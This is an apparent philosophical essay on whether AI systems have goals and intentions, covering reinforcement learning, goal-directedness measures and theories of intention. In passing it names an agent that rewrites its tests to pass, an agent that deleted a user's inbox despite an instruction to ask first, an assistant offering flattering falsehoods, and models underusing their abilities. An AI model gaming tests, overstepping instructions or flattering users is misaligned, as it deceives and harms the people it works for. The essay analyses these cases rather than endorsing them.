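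The first time the system takes the key, it gets no reward and its estimate for opening the chest is still 0, so the key's estimate stays at 0. When it then opens the chest, the error is 10 and the estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers the key, which gives no reward itself, because it leads to the chest. Butlin thinks that a history of this kind gives a system a goal, and that the system can then do better or worse by that goal's standard.

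Language models are a mixed case because they learn in several stages. A model first learns to predict existing text. Its guesses do not affect what comes next, so on Butlin's argument this stage gives it no goals. But developers can also train an AI agent by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. The agent's early commands then change what it reads later, and the training strengthens commands that lead to success at the end. On Butlin's account, agents trained this way are good candidates for having goals. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems.

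It is less clear which goals those would be. If developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, its goal might be to write working programs or merely to pass tests. An agent that rewrote the tests would fail at the first goal and succeed at the second, and the history of rewards may fit both. The same problem arises for animals. When a frog snaps at small dark moving things, the function of the snapping might be to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things, since in its ancestors' ponds these were usually the same.

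The account also makes agency depend entirely on a system's history. If a random process happened to produce a model with the same weights as a trained one, the two would behave identically, but on this account the random one would have no goals because it had never learned anything. Defenders of historical accounts accept this result. Critics think it suggests that a system's history is evidence of its goals but doesn't constitute them.

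### Commitment

Christine Korsgaard thinks that action has built-in standards, as a house does. A house is a shelter, so one that lets in the rain is bad by the standard of being a house. Similarly, someone who says she is going to write a book but never takes any of the necessary steps has not fully willed to write it. If she simply follows whichever impulse is strongest, she is moved by the impulse rather than moving herself. To act as a whole person, she needs principles that she regards as her own. Berdini's *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* discusses this theory as part of constitutivism, a larger project that derives the norms of action from the nature of action.

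The house has its standard because people need shelter, and in that respect it is like the thermostat. A person, however, must hold herself to the standard to act at all. David Enoch objected in 2006 that this does not yet give her a reason to care. She could instead be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything that agents do without accepting the standards that come with action. Korsgaard's defenders reply that deciding to be a shmagent would itself be an action, and so would fall under those standards.

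A machine would presumably count as an agent for Korsgaard if it could bind itself to principles and correct itself by them. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that systems built by optimisation cannot do this. The argument depends on the difference between rules and norms. A programmer can use a filter to enforce a rule such as "Do not output this word", but a norm such as "Do not assert anything without sufficient evidence" applies in situations that nobody has listed in advance.

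Sarma thinks that to be governed by norms, a system must be able to treat some actions as forbidden, not merely costly, and to stop when it is about to take one, without first calculating that stopping scores better. When a plane's instruments contradict each other in a storm, an autopilot keeps computing the best course from meaningless readings, while a human pilot recognises that something is wrong and overrides the autopilot.

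In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a language model's answers, a second model turns the rankings into a single score, and training adjusts the language model to raise that score. The score combines accuracy, politeness and safety, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If maximising the score determines everything the system does, it will give up any boundary for a higher score, and no warning signal can interrupt the maximising. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument, however sophisticated it becomes.

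The weak premise is that maximisation determines everything a trained model does. The score guides changes to the model during training, but the model normally answers users without one. A model trained with a single score need not weigh everything on a single scale. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced the pilot. Sarma replies that human beings use optimisation but are more than optimisers. That may be right, but whether it is also true of a trained model depends on how the model works internally, and we cannot tell that from the training method alone.

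The behaviour of current agents doesn't settle the question either. Yue's agent deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask first, as we would expect if her instruction was only one influence among many. But people also break firm commitments, and we don't conclude that they are incapable of having them.

### Prediction

Dennett's approach makes it much easier for a system to have a goal. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those goals given those beliefs. Someone playing against a chess program can do this without knowing anything about its code. She assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, so she expects it to take an undefended queen. If such predictions keep succeeding, then for Dennett the program has the goal of winning, and nothing further about its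 inner workings is required.

AI agents do well on this test. Anyone who has used a coding agent can predict that it will fix an error and rerun its tests, while trying to predict this from the billions of numbers in its model would be hopeless. A thermostat also passes, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts what it does. Dennett accepted this and saw no sharp line between thermostats and people. But the thermostat is a minimal case, since anyone who knows how it works can predict its behavior just as well without mentioning goals.

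Different goals can yield the same predictions. "It wants to help the user" and "it wants answers that users rate highly" predict the same behaviour in most conversations. But when a user prefers a flattering falsehood, an assistant that offers one fails at the first goal and succeeds at the second. Further observation may show which goal the system has. If it does not, Dennett would say that there is no further fact to find, and he would say the same about people. On his view, then, a system has no standards beyond those we attribute to it in predicting its behaviour. His opponents think that good predictions establish only goal-directedness, which is weaker than having a goal with normative force. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, raises a related doubt about whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

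### Whose goals are they?

Many people reject agency in machines for a simpler reason, which is that the goals belong to whoever built or uses the machine. The argument has three premises:

1. A system has agency only if it has goals of its own.
2. A goal that a system has only because a designer or user gave it one belongs to the designer or user, and not to the system.
3. Every goal of a present AI system is of this kind, or is a subgoal that serves one.

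It follows that no present AI system has agency. *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popa, 2021) makes the fullest case for the second and third premises. Popa's example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed into it, and it may decide to suggest a helpline. But its designers set the goal of improving the user's wellbeing, and any goals it sets for itself are steps towards that one. Popa thinks this would hold even for artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might build them because reproduction was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and the aims of the research project would then explain why the offspring existed. Animals, by contrast, have goals of survival and reproduction that nobody set.

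Popa holds that an AI system can have a minimal kind of agency because it behaves as if it had a goal, and that only more advanced agents act on goals of their own. Popa attributes this minimal notion to Barandiaran and colleagues, but they require the system to generate the norm itself. Popa allows the designers to supply it, so AI systems qualify as minimal agents when they otherwise would not.

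The usual reply is that human beings did not choose their basic goals either. Evolution made us want food, company and the safety of our children, and our parents and teachers added much of the rest. Dennett made the point in 1987 with a story about someone who wants to survive until the twenty-fifth century. He has himself frozen inside a robot that must find energy and avoid danger until then. Since he can't foresee what it will meet, he has to build it to form its own plans. All the robot's goals seem to derive from his, much as ours derive from our genes if, as biologists sometimes say, our bodies are vehicles that genes built for their own preservation. If we can still have goals of our own, the robot's origin should not prevent it from having them too.

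Reinforcement learning closely resembles evolution, since both shape behaviour by favouring whatever has worked. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Agency is not a natural kind* calls both optimising processes, but warns against overstating how well either optimises. Neither necessarily produces a creature that wants exactly what the process favoured. For example, evolution favoured reproduction, but many people want sex and use contraception.

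A defender of the second premise could say that designers have purposes and evolution doesn't, so a goal we get from evolution has no other owner and can only be ours. But parents have purposes too. If a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, and she grows up wanting to run it, the goal is hers even though they gave it to her for their own reasons. To keep the premise, its defenders have to say what the daughter has that the machine lacks.

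They could say that she can reflect on the goal and reject it. That is a form of self-government, and if agency required it, most animals would not be agents. They could also say that her life can go well or badly for her, which returns to something like the account of Barandiaran and colleagues. Either answer may be right, but then the goal fails to be the machine's own for some reason other than its having come from a designer.

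The reply also needs a further premise, because showing that a given goal can still be one's own does not establish that a machine has any goal at all. A thermostat also behaves as it does because of where it came from. The reply needs an account of how training gives a system a goal, rather than just making it useful for someone else's. Butlin's account of instrumental learning is one candidate. It would also cast doubt on the third premise, because if developers meant to reward working programs and produced an agent whose goal was to pass tests, nobody gave it that goal on purpose.

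### Systems that choose their own subgoals

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that present AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. They define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment, which does not require consciousness. Following Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, they expect a basic agent to interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction and adapt through experience. A bacterium does all this by continually adjusting to its environment to survive. They argue that AI systems work towards objectives that people programmed in advance, depend on static data and have no body through which to engage with the world.

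The point about static data is weaker for AI agents than for a chatbot that only answers questions. An agent that tries a command, reads the error message and tries something else has adapted to its circumstances. Notes that it saves can also affect what it does on a later task. This is more than a fixed response to a prompt, but it is more limited than an animal's learning, because the numbers inside the model usually stay the same and the agent loses what it learned if someone deletes the notes.

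van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that depends on this kind of individual history. In their model, what an agent does always depends on what that particular agent has learned and achieved, on the ways it is able to act, and on its environment. They concluded that the language models of the time were not agents. They suggested that one route to agency would be to combine an existing design for simulated characters, which store memories and consult them, with modules like Coscientist, a system that uses a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. Agents with saved notes and a range of tools now have some of both. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would also deny that a single-celled organism is an agent, since its reactions seem to depend on its species and not on what it has learned as an individual. The bacterium that Formosa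 and colleagues use as their model of agency would therefore fail this test.

An AI agent asked to repair a program may decide to reproduce the fault, look for its cause and write a new test, even if the user mentioned none of these steps. If the test fails, the agent can drop its theory about the cause and form another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats the capacity to identify and initiate such plans and subgoals as part of what problem-solving requires. An agent that does this is not following a rigid script, though Formosa and colleagues also describe AI systems as confined within the "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives".

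Choosing subgoals does not answer Popa's argument, however. The agent sets the new test as a standard for itself, but the test matters because the user asked the agent to repair the program and the test helps it do so. If the user cancels the request, a failed test no longer matters to anything the agent is doing.

The bacterium did not choose its ultimate goal either. Evolution fixed its tendency to seek food long before it existed, and it has much less freedom than a coding agent in choosing the steps. So having an objective fixed in advance cannot disqualify the coding agent. The bacterium has a better claim to agency only if its need to survive gives it a standard of its own. Formosa and colleagues would then have to explain, as Barandiaran and colleagues do, why survival should set a standard. Formosa and colleagues cite Dennett for the view that the goal-directedness of AI systems is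 more apparent than real, but on his account there is no deeper kind of goal-directedness than the kind we attribute to a system when doing so successfully predicts its behavior.

AI systems have also been compared to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems govern themselves, but not that they have basic agency, since a person raised under oppression still has goals and can fail to reach them.

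A subgoal that outlived its purpose would be better evidence that a system had a goal of its own. In the game with the key and the chest, the system learned to value keys because they led to chests. If someone moved it to a level with a hundred keys and a single chest, and it kept collecting keys long after it had the one it needed, it would be pursuing something that neither its designer nor its user had asked for. This could still be habit, but it would look more like a goal if the system found new ways to reach the keys when someone blocked the old ones.

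## Measuring whether behaviour is directed at a goal

A researcher who blocks the routes to the keys changes what the system's actions lead to, and can then see whether its behaviour changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to formally define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. This tests only for goal-directedness, not for normative force.

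### A mouse that passes and a thermostat that fails

Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the chance is only 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese and has learned these odds will go right, but so will a mouse that simply has a habit of going right. The test tells them apart by changing the setup and giving the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

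1. Put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. The mouse now goes left, so its policy depends on where the cheese is.
2. Put the cheese back, and make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side with probability 0.75. Going left now gives it the 0.70 chance, so it goes left. Its policy also depends on what its movements do.
3. Hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
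4. Go back to the original setup, but make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. It stops responding even to the location of the cheese, so its earlier changes of direction depended on their having an effect.

The mouse passes, and the procedure identifies its movement as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

A thermostat alone fails this test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy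 generally stays the same once training ends.

AI agents are harder to classify because their weights stay fixed during a task, but their behaviour can change with the text they read. If a note explains that the commands for deleting and archiving have swapped names, a competent coding agent will probably swap the commands it uses. One could say that its policy adapted to the change, or that a fixed policy received different text. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. If the researcher records the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the procedure will identify the position as the goal.

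The proof that the procedure finds the right agents also assumes that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way. A mouse that wants cheese but learns slowly could therefore fail the test.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a score instead of a yes-or-no test, and the score allows for systems that pursue a goal incompetently. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour, by comparing a forecast based on the goal with a random guess.

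Making such a forecast requires some assumption about how an imperfect system pursues a goal. For every average level of success that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the forecast assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single choice, this gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is 0 the forecast is a random guess, and as β rises it puts more and more weight on the best option. The score is

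MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/N_D) ) ]

The maximum is over all the forecasts m for the goal U, and the sum is over all the decisions D.

- U is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome and represents the proposed goal.
- π is the policy that the system actually follows, and E_π is the average over what happens when it follows that policy.
- Pa_D is what the system observes before it makes decision D.
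- log m(D | Pa_D) is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the option the system took. It is 0 for a certain and correct forecast, and negative otherwise.
- log(1/N_D) is the same quantity for a random guess among the N_D available options.
- The maximum selects the forecast that fits best, so a system can score above 0 without being good at reaching the goal.

Now suppose there is no ice, and a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right goes towards it 90% of the time. The best forecast gives that direction a probability of 0.9, so its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.325. A random guess between the two directions gets log 0.5 = −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. A nat is a unit of information like the bit, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

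| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Average log probability of the best forecast | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.693 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as unlikely to be doing so by accident as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

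The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, because each choice adds evidence about the goal. Ten choices like this one would allow up to 6.93 nats, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable. If the system cannot affect the outcome, every policy does equally well, the only forecast is a random guess, and the score is 0.

MEG and the causal test give different results for the thermostat. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one gets the full 0.693 nats per decision for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. It would fail the causal test only when someone changed the heater, and MEG measures behaviour under one set of conditions, so it does not detect this failure. MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of MEG compared with the causal test, and suggest that calculating MEG under changed conditions might fix it.

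### When the goal is unknown

If nobody knows what a system's goal might be, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest. For the mouse, there are effectively only three possibilities: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. In larger problems, they use a neural network to search for the highest-scoring function. The search can miss that function, so the result is only a lower bound.

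One experiment tested this measure in a small simulated world with a cliff, a gusty wind and a goal area that grew from one square to four. For the best policy, the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the goal was treated as unknown, the score stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a preference for those squares predicted its behaviour better than a preference for the whole area. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the one its designers rewarded.

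The search for a goal also needs limits, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can be predicted perfectly by assuming its goal is to do exactly those things. MacDermott and colleagues therefore leave the system's own actions out of the goal, and they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

### Did the model fail, or did it not try?

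A system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing the parts of a task on their own. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

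(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, the model is asked to build the tallest tower it can by choosing two blocks from a set. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues add the errors from this subtask to the true block heights in a simulation and pick the two blocks that look tallest. This gives the tower the model could have built if it had measured as carefully as it can.

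Suppose there are five blocks, and a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. With careful measuring, the model's towers would average 17 cm. If they actually average 16.5 cm, the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Perfect towers would average 17.5 cm, but the model loses nothing for missing the last half centimetre because that is beyond its ability.

In one of the three other tasks, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one and each update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task was the same except that the model had to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with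 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be due to chance. The most common problem was measuring too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking any.

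Language models often do worse on longer texts, which could have explained the drop. Everitt and colleagues tested this by having the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still performed well below its ability.

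"Unwillingness" may still be the wrong word for what they found. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing a different goal quite effectively. It may also just be more likely to measure again when the instructions cover only measuring. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

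### Looking inside the model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. On average, 97.3% of its moves were the best available on 7 × 7 grids, and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a preference for certain directions.

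Arghal and colleagues also put a key on some of the grids. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. This is a small real example of the system that keeps collecting keys it does not need. They suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. They did not test whether the model would find another route to the useless key if its way was blocked, so the result could reflect a goal or only a habit.

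A separate small network was trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity, to find out what the model represented about the grid. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. However, there are only four possible moves, so some of these matches could be chance. Changing the model's internal activity at a single layer also failed to change its moves, so it is unclear whether the model uses the reconstructed map.

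Neither experiment included a model released in 2026, so their results do not establish how fully current AI agents use their abilities or how easily a useless key would distract them.

### What a high score leaves open

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one measures only how well some formal model fits the system. A mouse that turns towards cheese in a maze may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same turn. Goals are even harder to infer when other agents are present. If two mice are competing for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bad at following the smell, or it may be bluffing.

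Experiments can rule out some of these goals. A researcher could swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first. But some finer distinctions will always remain untested. MEG has particular trouble telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if a coding agent can earn a good rating only by passing tests, its score for passing tests will be at least as high as its score for earning the rating, even if the rating is its only goal.

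A perfect score for the right goal would still not show whose goal it is. A satnav that always picks the quicker road at a fork scores the full 0.693 nats for the goal of getting home quickly, and so does a driver who knows the roads and does the same. The formula doesn't include where the goal came from. If the satnav picks a slow road, the driver who gave it the destination gets home late, whereas a driver who picks a slow road has failed at something they were trying to do. Everitt and colleagues' score has the same limitation, since it measures how fully a model pursues a goal that somebody else wrote in its prompt. Dennett would say that the satnav has a goal too, as he did of the thermostat. Anyone who thinks the driver's mistake is a different kind of failure needs an account of normative force to explain the difference.

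## Intention: evaluation, preference and commitment

A driver who wants to get home quickly and is comparing two roads on a map has a goal, but no intention yet about which road to take. On the working definition, she forms that intention by evaluating the roads, coming to prefer one and committing to it. This commitment, called action binding, means that she then plans and acts on that preference unless she has reason to reconsider.

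The steps are easier to see in a decision made well in advance. Suppose she lives in London, has to be in Edinburgh on Friday evening, and can fly or take the train.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | The traveller's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The options, beliefs about their results, and whatever matters to the agent | An assessment of each option | The plane is faster, but the train is cheaper and she can work on it |
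| Preference | The assessments | One option ranked first | She would rather take the train |
| Action binding | The option ranked first | A plan that controls later planning and conduct | She needs a ticket, and she can't have lunch in London on Friday |

Philosophers disagree about which part of this sequence is the intention. Davidson's later theory identifies it with a kind of evaluation, while Michael Bratman's identifies it with a commitment. Anscombe did not think an intentional action needs such a sequence.

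### Evaluation and the all-out judgement

Davidson's 1963 theory explained what it is to act with an intention. But someone can intend to build a squirrel house without having picked up a hammer, and may never do so. In that case, there is no action for a desire and a belief to cause. In *Intending* (1978), Davidson called this "pure intending" and asked what kind of state it is. He thought the same state must be present in most ordinary actions, because they take time. Someone writing the word "action" intends to write the "c" while still writing the "a".

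Davidson rejected the idea that an intention is a belief that one will act, because reasons for intending something are usually different from reasons for believing that one will do it. For example, a sailor intends to shorten the mainsail because a squall is coming and she doesn't want to capsize. Those are good reasons to shorten the sail, but in themselves they are not evidence that she will. Intending is also different from wanting. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week and could have gone, but he did not intend to, because the trip would have interfered with things he wanted more.

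Davidson's own answer distinguishes two kinds of judgement. In his view, a desire corresponds to a prima facie judgement that an action is desirable in so far as it has some feature, such as being an act of eating something sweet. An intention is an all-out judgement that the action is desirable, without that qualification. He drew the distinction because liking sweets is consistent with avoiding poison. If wanting something sweet meant judging that it is desirable to eat anything sweet, then eating a poisoned sweet would be both desirable and undesirable, since most of us also judge that it is undesirable to eat anything poisonous.

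An all-out judgement still depends on what the person believes. Someone who intends to eat a sweet assumes that it isn't poisoned, but "unless it is poisoned" is not part of the intention. If it were, the intention would also have to include every other circumstance in which they would not eat the sweet, and nobody could list them all. Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what is desirable, given what one now knows and believes.

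On this theory, the traveller's intention to take the train is simply her all-out judgement in favour of taking it. Davidson said explicitly that an intention need not be anything like a resolve or a commitment, so he supports the first part of the three-step account but not the last.

### From several reasons to one preference

The traveller has reasons on both sides and has to get from these to a single ranking. In a 1970 essay on weakness of will, Davidson argued that she can't do this by deduction, and compared her position to a weather forecaster's. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red sky at night makes dry weather almost certain. If both occur on the same evening, we can't conclude that it almost certainly will rain and almost certainly won't. Each sign only supports a conclusion, and the forecaster has to weigh one against the other.

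Davidson wrote judgements about reasons in the same way:

pf(a is better than b, r)

Here pf stands for "prima facie", and the formula means that the considerations r support a over b. The price supports the train and the speed supports the plane, and these judgements don't contradict each other. If r contains everything the traveller considers relevant, her judgement is an "all things considered" one, but it is still a judgement about what r supports. In an all-out judgement she drops r and concludes that a is better than b, which doesn't follow logically from the all-things-considered judgement.

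### Action binding and plans

Suppose the traveller judges on Monday that the train is better than the plane. If an intention is only an evaluation, she could reasonably compare the two again on Tuesday and on Wednesday. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that intentions also settle such questions ahead of time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, he thought this lets people decide early about situations in which they will have no chance to think, or will think badly, as well as carry out long projects and coordinate with one another.

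Even a very strong desire does not settle what the traveller will do. Once she has decided to take the train, a slightly cheaper flight does not normally reopen the question, although a rail strike should. Her plan is also partial, so she still has to choose a particular train and buy a ticket. According to Bratman, if she intends an end and believes that some means is necessary for it, rationality requires her to intend the means too. A desire to see Edinburgh, by contrast, could last for years without requiring her to look up a timetable. Finally, her plan excludes options that conflict with it. She can want to be both on Friday's midday train and at lunch in London without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that she can't do both.

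Bratman rejected the view that a decision simply adds another reason to be weighed, because a bad decision could then justify itself. If flying were slightly better and the traveller irrationally chose the train, the extra weight of her decision might make the train the rational choice. The view would also make the demands of a plan too weak, since having settled on the train is more than one consideration among many.

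If the plan is not itself a reason, it is unclear why she should stick to it. Bratman answered in 1987 that people who plan consistently and don't keep reopening questions get more of what they want in the long run. But if the benefits of this habit give her a reason to follow this particular plan, making a bad decision can again give her a reason to act on it. If they don't, she may benefit from a habit that sometimes makes her act irrationally. Bratman later added that coherent plans are part of governing oneself, which has a value beyond its results. He also came to say that rationality forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary and not intending that means, so the traveller can comply by buying a ticket or by giving up the trip.

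Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny have called such requirements a myth and think there are only reasons for acting in one way or another. This dispute is about why plans ought to bind us, and one can accept Bratman's description of how plans usually work without taking a side.

Bratman himself described a case that complicates the requirement that intentions be consistent. A player aims at two targets, knowing that when she hits one, the other will vanish. If she hits the left one, she does so intentionally. But she was aiming at the right one in the same way, so if she intended to hit the left, she presumably intended to hit both, which she knew was impossible. Bratman concluded that she intended only to try for each. Hugh McCann objected that this creates too many states that resemble intentions. It may be simpler to say that she intended to hit both, and that a good reason can override the consistency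 requirement.

### Equally good options

Buridan's ass is a hungry donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Shoppers can make such choices, taking a tin from the shelf while knowing that it is no better than the one beside it. In 1985 Bratman used this kind of choice to argue against Davidson's view that an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of an action. If the judgement is that the action is better than every alternative, the shopper can't intend to take the tin she picks. If the judgement is only that the action is no worse than the alternatives, she can make it about both tins, and then she intends to take each of them even if she knows that she can take only one.

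Eugene Chislenko defends the view that nobody can decide between options they judge to be equal. He suggests that we can let ourselves drift until one stands out, as a donkey between two bales of hay might end up slightly closer to one of them. But some options are what Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that neither is better, yet they are too different to count as equally good. Someone choosing between careers in law and music might be in this position. A slightly higher salary in law would not settle the matter, so waiting for a small advantage would not help.

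These cases also count against the three-step account if preferring an option means judging it better. Its defenders can reply that the middle step only requires something to put one option ahead, and that a whim or a coin toss is enough. But then it is hard to say where selecting an option ends and committing to it begins. However, the same cases support the commitment step. A woman who chooses law may think no more highly of it than she did the day before, yet she now applies to law schools and turns down auditions. Her evaluation of the two careers does not explain this change.

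### Acting against one's own evaluation

Davidson described lying in bed after a hard day and realising that he had not brushed his teeth. His teeth were strong, decay was slow at his age, and getting up might ruin his night's sleep. He judged that, everything considered, he would do better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush his teeth was too strong, and he got up and brushed them. In most examples of weakness of will, someone gives in to pleasure and neglects a duty. Davidson chose an example in which someone acts from a sense of duty against his better judgment, to show that the problem belongs to the theory of action and not specifically to morality.

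The problem is that he found three claims self-evident, although they seem to contradict one another:

1. If someone wants to do x more than y and believes they are free to do either, they will do x if they intentionally do one of the two.
2. If someone judges that x would be better than y, they want to do x more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do y while judging that x would be better.

Davidson's solution was that the second and third claims involve different kinds of judgement. The man in bed judges that everything he considers relevant supports staying there. He also makes the all-out judgement that brushing his teeth is better, and that judgement is his intention. This is irrational but not contradictory, like believing that the evidence points to rain and still expecting a dry day.

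Few philosophers have found this convincing. A smoker can see that the reasons on balance favour quitting, conclude that quitting is better, and light another cigarette anyway. If she can do that, her intention to smoke is not a judgement that smoking is better.

The three-step account explains the smoker more easily because it does not identify her intention with an evaluation. Its defenders can say that she evaluated the options correctly, but that her craving helped determine which she preferred. They then have to admit that evaluation is only one influence on preference, which raises the question of whether intention needs evaluation at all. People wave to a friend without weighing anything up, and they drum their fingers intentionally for no particular reason.

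Davidson required only that people have attitudes and beliefs from which they could have reasoned to an intentional action, given the time. They need not deliberate before acting. On this reading, the three steps show what an intention depends on and need not be separate events in someone's mind. This explains the wave, since the person who waves wants to greet a friend. Drumming one's fingers is harder to explain, because it may have no purpose. Bratman has conceded that there can be intentional action without an intention of the kind he describes. The three steps therefore fit intentions for the future better than they fit intentional action in general.

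Weakness can also affect the commitment alone. Suppose the smoker quits in January, and at a party in February she persuades herself that one cigarette would do no harm. When she lights it, she does what she then judges best, so she is not acting against her evaluation. But she made her resolution to withstand moments like this one, and she has dropped it too easily. Richard Holton calls this a failure of will and distinguishes it from acting against one's better judgement. A theory that identified intentions with evaluations would have trouble explaining what went wrong.

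### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, and you are free to change your mind about drinking.

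You know at midnight that by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking the toxin. If you plan to collect the money and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink the toxin. The contract rules out tricks such as having yourself hypnotised, arranging to forget the facts, or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

Kavka pointed out that if an intention were a command to yourself, you could simply give the command at midnight. He thought that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so you can't form the intention, or can only with extreme difficulty. Similarly, he said, you can't believe something merely because somebody will pay you to, since your beliefs depend on your evidence. He allowed that a person who took pride in never breaking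 a promise to herself might succeed in forming the intention, because she would have a reason to drink.

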